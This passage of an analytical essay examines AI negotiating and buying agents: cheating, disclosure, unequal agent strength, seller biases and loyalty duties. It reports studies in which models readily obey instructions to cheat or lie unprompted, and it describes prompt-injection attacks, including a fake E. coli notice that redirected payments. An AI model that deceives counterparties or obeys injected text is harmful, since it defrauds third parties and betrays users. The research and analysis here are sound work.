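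The larger difference was in how often human and model agents obeyed. Köbis and colleagues passed the instructions to human agents and to four language models, and paid the people for following them. The human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 95%. In a second task, where underreporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the models still complied about 60% of the time. The models cheated just as readily when given instructions written for a person, so the wording doesn't explain the gap.

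The newest of those models dates from 2024, and current ones might refuse more often. But the Vending-Bench results suggest that the problem persists, because models in those tests lied without being specifically asked to. Warnings helped with the older models. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, while general reminders about fairness did less. To use such a ban in a negotiation, someone would have to anticipate each kind of lie.

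Users may not want the remedy. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If buyers of AI agents behave similarly, competition could reward developers whose agents cheat for their users, and developers' own honesty rules would go against what customers want.

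### Whether people should know they face an agent

Businesses already use AI to bargain with people. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions chatbots that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS. A business might prefer not to reveal that its negotiator is an AI if people bargain harder against machines.

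Fu and colleagues tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Two players had to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they made a counter-offer, and if the first player rejected that, they made a final offer. Each rejection cut the points to 60% of their previous value for the first player and 40% for the second. Participants played ten rounds and earned money from one of them.

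One group bargained with other participants. A second bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive the AI's points. A third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could determine what another participant received. Everyone knew whether they were bargaining with a person or an AI.

| Counterparty | Average first offer by participants | Equal splits offered | Offers below 50 that participants accepted |
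|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.7 | 27 of 130 | 85.3% |
| An AI | 38.2 | 9 of 130 | 86.0% |
| An AI whose earnings may go to a person | 38.3 | 11 of 130 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, and they weren't significantly more generous when someone might receive the AI's earnings. They were more willing to accept a low offer in that case, perhaps because rejecting it could hurt another participant. However, the instructions said only that participants' own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may not have realized that their choices could affect someone else. A clearer explanation might have had a larger effect.

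In the car sale, 3.5% of the $2,000 between the two reservation prices is $70. If buyers responded in the same way, an owner whose agent admitted to being an AI would lose about that much. This is the best argument against disclosure, since the owner has done nothing to deserve a worse price and may have used an agent because she is bad at haggling. But hiding that the agent is an AI would take the $70 from a buyer who would have offered less if told. An agent that claims to be human is also lying about a fact, like one that invents a rival offer.

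Telling people that they are dealing with an AI will not necessarily make them more careful. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people moved their counter-offers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. Someone who trusts an algorithm's numbers would be easy for an agent to deceive with invented ones. Other studies that Fu and colleagues review found more suspicion. Borthakur and colleagues (2025), for example, found that people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, though not in Osaka.

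A notice that reads only "you are talking to an AI" is therefore not enough. The counterparty also needs to know whom the agent acts for, so that she doesn't mistake it for a neutral adviser. Knowing this could lead her to accept a low offer, as the Osaka participants readily did when a person might benefit. But she is still better off weighing a true fact than bargaining under a false belief, and if she knows the agent works for the other side, she has a reason to ask for proof of a rival quote.

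Everyone in the Osaka experiment knew what they were bargaining with, so it can't show how people bargain with an AI they mistake for a human. A follow-up could leave the counterparty's identity unstated for some participants and ask them afterwards what they had assumed. It would also need an agent that bargains in conversation, because GPT-5.4 could only propose numbers and opened with an offer of 40 points in almost every round.

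## Is it unfair to send a stronger agent against a weaker one?

An agent can be honest and still cost the other side money because it bargains better. In experiments, people with weaker agents paid more when buying and earned less when selling. Using an agent that outbargains a competent one is hard to distinguish from hiring a good lawyer. Profiting from an agent so weak that it breaks its own user's instructions is harder to defend.

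### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

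Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, meaning that participants exchanged the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

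Every market offered the same items, so Anthropic could compare the prices each model got. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the mean price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

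The models were assigned at random, but which items sold, and to whom, was not random. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference reflects better searching rather than better haggling. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the $2.45 estimate, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items.

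### Whether the losers noticed

Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. These averages could hide some unfairness. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", a Haiku user who overpaid for a lamp and sold a bike for too little would give two ratings that cancelled out.

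Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but it might also occur if three-quarters of people preferred their Opus results. The sample is therefore too small to show that the disadvantage goes unnoticed.

Still, these participants had an advantage over ordinary users because they could see all four sets of results. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't normally learn that another agent would have got $65.

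The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The gap might be larger or smaller when a business bargains with strangers.

### What a weak agent costs buyers and sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models on simulated sales. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and used 50 of them in the main experiment. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

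Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a mismatch by using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as weak ones. The table covers 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount off retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
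| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers. The 14% is a fall in the payment. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes it as lost profit, but the loss of profit would be larger. If a dealer pays $16,000 for a car and sells it for $17,200 instead of $20,000, revenue falls by 14% and profit by 70%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes probably dominate the last column. The discounts show the same pattern.

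Some of the losses came from plain mistakes. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the other seven models stayed below 3%. Agents overspent only when the user's budget was below the retail price. As sellers, the same two weak models sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost.

Richer users had a different problem, because agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with small budgets, and some paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary.

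Better models have since replaced all of these, and GPT-3.5 was already two years old when the study appeared, so the exact error rates are out of date. But the gap between large and small models may last. When Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of the same model, the larger versions generally got better deals. Project Deal later found a gap between two models that were both current. As long as companies sell small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones, users will probably have agents of unequal strength.

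### The same model with different instructions

People can also get unequal results from identical models. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had each participant write two sets of instructions for agents bargaining over a 2020 Toyota Camry, one for a buyer and one for a seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between them left $4,000 to share. Everyone had the same facts and the same goal, since their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. They could test drafts as often as they liked before their agents bargained with other people's.

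Who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation in results, according to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk that Imas gave in January 2026. The writers' measured traits, such as personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17%.

The sex of the person who wrote an agent's instructions also predicted results, and the gap ran in the opposite direction from the one between human negotiators. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a second-hand account by a company that sells simulated customers, adds that women did worse than men when they sold in person, but their agents did better than men's. It doesn't give the size of either gap. Since no agent knew anyone's sex, the difference must have come from what men and women wrote, not from the kind of prejudice that name audits detect.

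Delegation also seems to make even splits less common. eLLMo reports that about 35% of the human deals split the $4,000 evenly, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. Imas and colleagues call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. A user can't simply buy this skill the way they can buy access to a better model.

In Project Deal, the model mattered, but asking for tough bargaining made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions, since one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request. In Imas and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing the model made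 "not much of a difference".

The two results may be compatible. In Project Deal, a standard interview collected the information each agent needed, which may have reduced the effect of differences in how well people write. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything their participants wrote. If the interview did help, a developer could reduce inequality between users by having the agent ask good questions before bargaining.

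### Which styles won

A competition in February 2025 gives better evidence of which instructions work. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, a tenancy and a job offer, had several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on the terms that mattered less to them.

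Agents with warm instructions, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often but gained less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents gained more. In the tenancy and job negotiations, warm agents still did better overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. MIT's Sloan business school quotes Vaccaro as saying that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. However, the participants chose their own styles, so those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

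A stronger agent isn't necessarily nastier. A user who wants good results over many negotiations has some reason to prefer an agent that the other side likes dealing with. But a pleasant agent can still bargain better than the other side's agent, which leaves the question of whether that advantage is fair.

### The comparison with a better lawyer

In the car sale, the owner will accept no less than $7,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $9,000, so equally matched agents might settle at $8,000. If the owner has the stronger agent and gets $8,300, the buyer still pays $700 less than her limit, and her agent could have walked away. The owner's stronger agent doesn't make hers weaker, just as hiring an excellent lawyer doesn't make the other side's lawyer worse. If the stronger agent held back, it would serve its own user badly.

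People already bargain on unequal terms without agents, because they differ greatly in how well they haggle and in what professional help they can afford. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and brokers. They accept that weaker agents lose to stronger ones, but leave open whether this is worse than existing inequalities. Someone who haggles badly might do better with a mediocre agent than alone. Project Deal can't test this, because none of its markets had people bargaining for themselves.

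One objection is that the advantage is hidden. A buyer who sees that the owner has a lawyer can hire one herself, take more time or refuse to continue, but she can't see which model the owner is using. Secrecy alone doesn't make an advantage unfair, though. The buyer also can't see the lowest price the owner would accept or how much the owner has read about used cars, and few people would say she has a right to know either.

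It is more troubling that she may not know her agent is weak. People who hire a cheap lawyer usually know they have done so, but the Haiku users in Project Deal didn't know which model they had. Her complaint is mainly against whoever supplied her agent, since the car's owner may not know it is weak either. A supplier that offers several grades of agent could at least tell users that the cheaper ones get worse prices.

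Scale is a better reason to reject the comparison with lawyers, because a good lawyer has limited hours, while a large company could use its best agent with every customer at once. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that people can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A household that spent $20,000 a year through a weak agent and overpaid by 2% would lose $400 a year, although no single overpayment would be worth a complaint. If better agents cost more, such losses would fall mostly on people with less money. That makes unequal representation a problem for society even if no individual user has done anything wrong.

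### When the weaker agent makes a mistake

The defence of the stronger agent assumes that both sides gain from the deal. But if the buyer's agent agrees to pay $9,400, the buyer is worse off than with no deal, and she hasn't consented to the price, because she told her agent not to pay it. If the owner's agent learned her limit from the conversation and closes at $9,400 anyway, it is doing something like keeping extra change that a cashier handed over by mistake. If it doesn't know her limit, it has done nothing wrong, but she loses just as much.

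Prompt injection is even harder to excuse. It means slipping text into a message so that another agent treats it as a command. In the negotiation competition, Vaccaro and colleagues found it to be an effective strategy that ordinary negotiation theory doesn't explain. Winning this way resembles bribing the other side's lawyer rather than hiring a better one.

### Guaranteeing everyone an adequate agent

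Competition over agents may also be wasteful. Anthropic's estimates imply that switching from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 when the seller does it and lowers it by $2.45 when the buyer does, so if both switched, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Each side would have a reason to upgrade, and both might pay more for their agents to reach nearly the same price. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) make a more general argument of this kind in *Position*, which models the design of agents as a game and shows that everyone can end up worse off when each agent serves only its own side. But stronger agents could also create value, for example by finding trades that weaker ones miss.

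Pattison and colleagues mention a proposal to certify agents so that they bargain only with others of similar ability. This would protect weaker agents from mismatches but leave their users with fewer people to trade with. Sharp and colleagues point out that limiting how capable agents may be would hold back useful ones.

They find it more promising to guarantee everyone an adequate agent, even if some people have better ones. The idea draws on John Rawls, a political philosopher who argued that justice requires a fair distribution of the things people need whatever their plans in life. Such a guarantee would let the car's owner use the best agent she can find, while protecting the buyer from being represented by an agent that ignores her budget. It wouldn't close the whole gap. Haiku 4.5 was good enough to trade for its users all week, but its buyers still paid $2.45 more per item.

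## Do buying agents choose fairly among sellers?

Buying agents often choose between equally good sellers for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a listing's position on the page or whose offer arrives first. They also favour brands they recognise. Most of the evidence on actual purchases comes from 2025 models. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents disfavour minority-owned sellers.

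### Why an arbitrary choice can be unfair

Suppose eight shops sell equally good headphones at the same price, and 1,000 people a month send an agent to buy a pair. If the agent chose at random, each shop would make about 125 sales. If it always took the first listing, one shop would make all 1,000, and the other seven would have to pay for a better position or stop selling headphones. They would lose their income even though their offers were no worse and the agent had no prejudice against any group.

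Agents built on the same model repeat the same quirk for every user, while the quirks of many different human shoppers partly cancel out. No shop is entitled to a sale, but one that loses a sale for a bad reason will keep losing sales for it. The user gains nothing from this and may end up with a worse product, whereas in hard bargaining the user at least gains what the counterparty loses.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) propose "equal rank at equal content" as a standard of fairness. Under this standard, an agent can still prefer whatever is cheaper or better.

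### Eight products on a simulated page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what drives agents' choices. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent looked at a screenshot and bought whatever would suit a typical person. For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages with the products in random positions. They also randomly changed prices, ratings and review counts and assigned tags such as "Sponsored", so they could measure the effect of each feature separately.

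They then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score, U. The chance that the agent buys product j depends on its score relative to the others on the page:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

If all eight products were identical, each position should get 12.5% of purchases. The estimates imply much less equal shares:

| Model | Best position | Share | Worst position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
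| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

As with job applicants, the harm comes from a fixed order. If the shop shuffles its listings for every visitor, equally good sellers will still be chosen equally often over time.

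The scores can also be used to express a product's position as a change in price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and each unit of log price subtracted 1.623. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore multiply its price by exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, and sell as much as before. The same move would offset a price rise of 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 are extrapolations, since only about one in a hundred of the random price changes doubled a price.

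Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect for Gemini. Position also affected the agents' choices when they read a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so page layout can't be the whole cause.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) later found that position had a much smaller effect on some models. They gave models, mostly older ones, two closely matched products and raised the price of one until its advantage disappeared. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models whose choices depended strongly on price, but more than 80% for two small models whose choices depended little on it. Position may have been worth so much more on Allouah and colleagues' pages because the products there also differed in brand, rating and reviews, which made price differences harder to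 notice.

### An update that changed who sold

During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. With the preview, the odds of a purchase were about 7% lower in the top row than in the bottom row. With the official release, they were about 80% higher.

Sales changed too, although the products and prices stayed the same. A different brand of office lamp became the best seller, and the Fitbit Versa watch's market share fell by about 25 percentage points. A real seller could lose much of its income this way without knowing that anything had changed. Adapting would also be hard, because a listing written to suit one version may do badly with the next.

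### Whoever answers first

Sellers may also have agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. Up to 300 fictional businesses, which were contractors or Mexican restaurants, served 100 customers. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase had value to the customer only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

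The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, paying without waiting to compare alternatives. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

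Agents accepted early proposals 10 to 30 times as often as late ones, which Bansal and colleagues describe as an advantage for speed over quality. That ratio doesn't show how much worse an early offer could be and still be accepted, but an agent that pays before a second offer arrives can't find out whether that offer is better. If agents buy this way, businesses would have more reason to buy faster software than to improve their food, and a small restaurant with a slow system could lose customers who would have preferred it.

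The order of the search results mattered less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, the stronger models chose each about equally often, unlike the agents in the mock shop. Perhaps the agents' preference for whatever comes first took effect later, when the proposals arrived.

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, so more search results did not give more sellers a real chance. Customers' total gains also fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 results instead of three.

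### How sellers and platforms can exploit agents

A seller can tailor its listing to the agent. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures for a page and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. The changes made no significant difference in three-quarters of cases. But a new title for a desk pad raised its share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points, taking share from rival products that had not changed.

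Simple claims can also sway a buying agent. In Buecheler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o accepted a price 12.9% higher for headphones described as a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers, and 19.8% higher for headphones described as recommended by audio experts. With Claude Sonnet, the same claims raised the accepted price by less than 2%.

Some tactics harm rivals directly. Bansal and colleagues had one business insert fake emergency instructions into its description, where it claimed that a competitor had closed after an E. coli outbreak. Such attacks often redirected all payments to the attacker when the customer agents ran on GPT-4o or one of the weaker open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them almost completely.

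The platform has more power than any seller, because it controls the order of listings and the tags. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance slightly, but a seller who pays for a better position may still be chosen more often overall.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a platform and six sellers of different quality learned by trial and error what earned them money. The sellers could embellish their descriptions and pay for prominence, and the platform chose how much those payments affected the ranking. A formula replaced the buying agent, with biases based partly on the mock-shop results.

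When both sides learned, shoppers' average gain (quality minus price) fell by 37.1%. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%, slightly more than the one sixth it would get from an equal split. Better sellers lost those sales, and sellers' profits fell overall because they were also paying for prominence. The platform gained less than shoppers and sellers lost. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and the sellers exploit the same weakness without agreeing to.

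When the platform ranked products purely by quality, sellers' embellishment raised shoppers' gains by 9.6%. Better sellers earned more per sale and could afford to embellish more, so the embellishment drew the agent toward good products. It became harmful only when the ranking depended entirely on payments. If this is right, how a platform ranks listings matters more to shoppers than what sellers write.

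The exact figures deserve caution because the formula made position matter eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price, which may not be true of current models. Affonso also reports a 27% loss when only the platform learned. But sellers paid nothing for prominence in that condition, and those payments were the platform's only income, so it is unclear what the platform could have learned. This weakens the paper's claim that the platform and sellers together do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

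### Known brands and newcomers

The best evidence on current models concerns brand names. Monaco and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, rank five product pages in answer to questions based on Italian web searches. They changed only the brand and product names on one page. That page ranked 3.21 on average under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones.

When both products had the same invented name, a little-known real brand still ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand. The difference between better-known and lesser-known real brands was too small to distinguish from chance. The penalty therefore seems to fall mainly on brands whose names weren't in the model's training data, which would include any company founded after training. Rewriting the page without changing the facts improved a product's rank by at most 0.05 places.

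A careful person might also prefer a familiar brand, because an established company is more likely to honour a warranty. But this preference resembles statistical discrimination, and if every agent has the same preference, a good new company may never get the sales it needs to become known.

A preference for known brands can decide every recommendation when the products are otherwise identical. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models chose among one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, and they recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But in one-to-one comparisons, an invented brand won half the time when its rating was less than a tenth of a star higher. When brand, position and product details all varied, product details such as price and rating explained 82.4% of the differences in ranking, position 6.5% and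 brand 1.2%.

A newcomer can also win recommendations by lying. When one invented brand added authoritative claims, such as made-up clinical evidence, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%, so the claims no longer helped much. But invented brands that made no such claims while others did got no recommendations. An honest newcomer would therefore be under pressure to make false claims too.

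### Foreign, small and minority-owned sellers

Models' shopping advice often favors American companies. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models 2,070 questions in March 2025. For running shoes, GPT-4o typically recommended American brands about four times as often as European ones, although the world's ten largest brands by sales included four American and three European companies. The researchers asked in English and did not control for quality or price, so some of the difference may reflect what English-speaking shoppers buy.

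The bias may also depend on where the model comes from. Monaco and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Betello and colleagues in which models from the United States, Europe and China each favoured brands from their own region when ranking products. Telling the model the user's location could correct this. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that older models gave local brands more negative descriptions than global ones.

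Agents might help small sellers with good offers in some markets. When several merchants offer the same item on Amazon, the company's BuyBox algorithm picks a default seller. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compares that choice with the choices of agents that can see every offer, and suggests that agents designed to serve users could counter such algorithms. However, the comparison covers price, delivery and ratings, not the size of the business.

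Minority-owned sellers are also worth testing, because Salinas and colleagues found that older models suggested lower opening offers to people with Black-sounding names. A researcher could randomly assign an owner's name, a location and a company age to each listing in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, then have current models choose among otherwise identical products. The researcher should run the test both with and without differences in price and rating, because a preference that decides every tie may disappear once the products differ. A researcher could also deliver proposals in random order in Magentic Marketplace to check whether current models still take the first offer when a later one is better.

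## What does loyalty to the user require, and where does it end?

Loyalty justifies most hard bargaining and requires an agent to keep its user's secrets. It does not excuse lying about facts or charging people more because of their race or sex. Bluffing about the user's limits is a closer case, and it is harder to excuse when software does it.

### What agency law asks of an agent

Section 8.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. The next few sections prohibit an agent from taking a benefit from the other side, representing an adverse party, helping the principal's competitors, or using the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Section 8.09 adds a duty to follow the principal's lawful instructions.

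Loyalty rules mostly protect the principal from an agent who serves somebody else. An agent selling a car for its owner can't take $200 from a buyer for recommending a low offer, or tell a buyer it feels sorry for that the owner would accept $7,000. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that a fiduciary (someone bound to act for another person) must further that person's best interests as well as treat them fairly and honestly. An agent that always aimed for the midpoint between the two sides' price limits would be fair to the buyer but disloyal to an owner who wanted a good price.

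But if the owner would rather sell cheaply to a young family, a loyal agent asks for less. Under Section 8.06, a principal can also consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that matter. By analogy, an agent whose developer built it to refuse certain tactics could still be loyal if users know about the refusals and accept them.

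Human agents may have some room to refuse even lawful instructions. According to Oregon Realtors, a real-estate agent's duty of obedience does not require the agent to do anything illegal, unethical or in conflict with the agent's other legal duties. The Restatement mentions only lawfulness as a limit on obedience.

None of these duties legally binds software. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl explain that agency law fits software badly because it rests on mutual consent and disciplines agents through penalties that do not deter software. The duty of loyalty is therefore a standard for designing AI agents, and people are responsible for what the software does.

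### What an agent owes the other side

Third parties can't demand an agent's loyalty, but they can expect it not to defraud them. An agent is always liable for its own wrongs, whether or not the principal is liable too, according to H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a short guide in an open law casebook. In its example, a man helping to sell a bicycle claims that it is made of vibranium, a metal from comic books. This is fraud, and he is liable for it even if he lied out of loyalty to the bicycle's owner. She is also liable if she told customers that he would help with the sale.

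Agency law also protects third parties from uncertainty about whom they are dealing with. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a third party can sue an agent that causes a loss by exceeding the authority it claimed to have. If an agent hides that it represents someone, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. These rules help a seller judge whether a buyer can pay, but they don't entitle either side to know the other's reservation price.

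Such protections also benefit principals. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, third parties would stop dealing with agents. A rule that protects third parties can therefore cost a user money in one sale and still make agents more useful to users in general.

### What equal treatment can cost the user

Loyalty and equal treatment can conflict even when an agent tells no lies and makes no mistakes. Suppose an owner values her car at $8,000, and her agent makes each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Buyers come from two equally common groups. The most a buyer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $9,000 to $11,000 in group A, and any amount from $9,000 to $13,000 in group B.

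At a price p between $9,000 and $11,000, the share of group A that buys is (11,000 − p) / 2,000. Each sale gains the owner p − 8,000, so her expected gain from a group A buyer is:

(p − 8,000) × (11,000 − p) / 2,000

This is zero at $8,000 and $11,000 and peaks halfway between, at $9,500. Three-quarters of group A would buy at that price, so the owner gains an average of 1,500 × 0.75 = $1,125. For group B the formula is (p − 8,000) × (13,000 − p) / 4,000, which peaks at $10,500, where the owner gains an average of 2,500 × 0.625 = $1,562.50. Since the groups are equally common, her average gain is $1,343.75 per buyer met.

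If the agent must quote everyone the same price, her expected gain is the average of the two formulas:

(p − 8,000) × (35,000 − 3p) / 8,000

Her gain peaks at $1,260.42, when the price is about $9,833. A price above $11,000 would lose all of group A and earn less than $750 per buyer met. A price below $9,000 would only reduce her gain, because everyone would already buy at $9,000.

| | One price | Separate prices |
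|---|---|---|
| Price quoted to group A | $9,833 | $9,500 |
| Price quoted to group B | $9,833 | $10,500 |
| Share of group A that buys | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Share of group B that buys | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Owner's average gain per buyer met | $1,260.42 | $1,343.75 |
| Average gain of a group A buyer | $340.28 | $562.50 |
| Average gain of a group B buyer | $1,253.47 | $781.25 |

Group pricing earns the owner about $83 more per buyer met, an increase of 6.6%. Quotes to group B are about $667 higher than the single price, and quotes to group A are about $333 lower. An agent that cared only about her benefit would therefore price by group.

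Buyers as a whole lose more than the owner gains. Their average gain falls by $125, from $796.88 to $671.88. The agent sells to 68.75% of buyers either way, but separate prices shift some sales from group B buyers to group A buyers who value the car less.

The exact figures depend on the generous assumptions that the agent knows each group's range and can always tell which group a buyer belongs to, and that buyers can't haggle or send a friend from the other group. They also depend on a failed sale leaving the owner with a car worth $8,000, which is a better fit for a dealer with many similar cars than for a private seller who can wait for the next enquiry.

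The conflict also disappears if the agent's beliefs about the groups are wrong. Suppose group B's limits are really the same as group A's. Quoting group B $10,500 would then earn the owner 2,500 × 0.25 = $625 per buyer, instead of the $1,125 she would get at $9,500. Loyalty alone is therefore reason enough for an agent not to act on a false stereotype. The large name-based differences that Salinas and colleagues found in older models' offers may have been partly due to such stereotypes. But some differences between groups are real, and in those cases loyalty and equal treatment require different prices.

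### The lawyer as a friend

Lawyers face a similar conflict when serving a client's interests harms someone else. The Practice's *Professionalism in the 21st Century* (2015) describes one view of lawyers as "hired guns", who serve their clients and are limited only by the law. The best-known moral defence of such partiality is *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), by the legal philosopher Charles Fried. He assumes that the lawyer scrupulously obeys the law and asks whether such a lawyer's professional life deserves respect.

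Fried starts from the idea that morality does not require people to give everyone's interests equal weight. For example, someone may spend an evening helping a friend even if a stranger needs help more. Fried then argues that lawyers may favor their clients in the same way, because a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose, who takes on the client's interests in dealing with the legal system.

Fried does not extend this defence to wrongs that a lawyer personally does to someone. He thinks a lawyer may use an unjust rule for a client, such as a time limit that cancels an honest debt, because the injustice comes from the rule, but may not lie to an opponent or humiliate a witness. He would therefore not excuse a human agent who cited an invented quote to a supplier.

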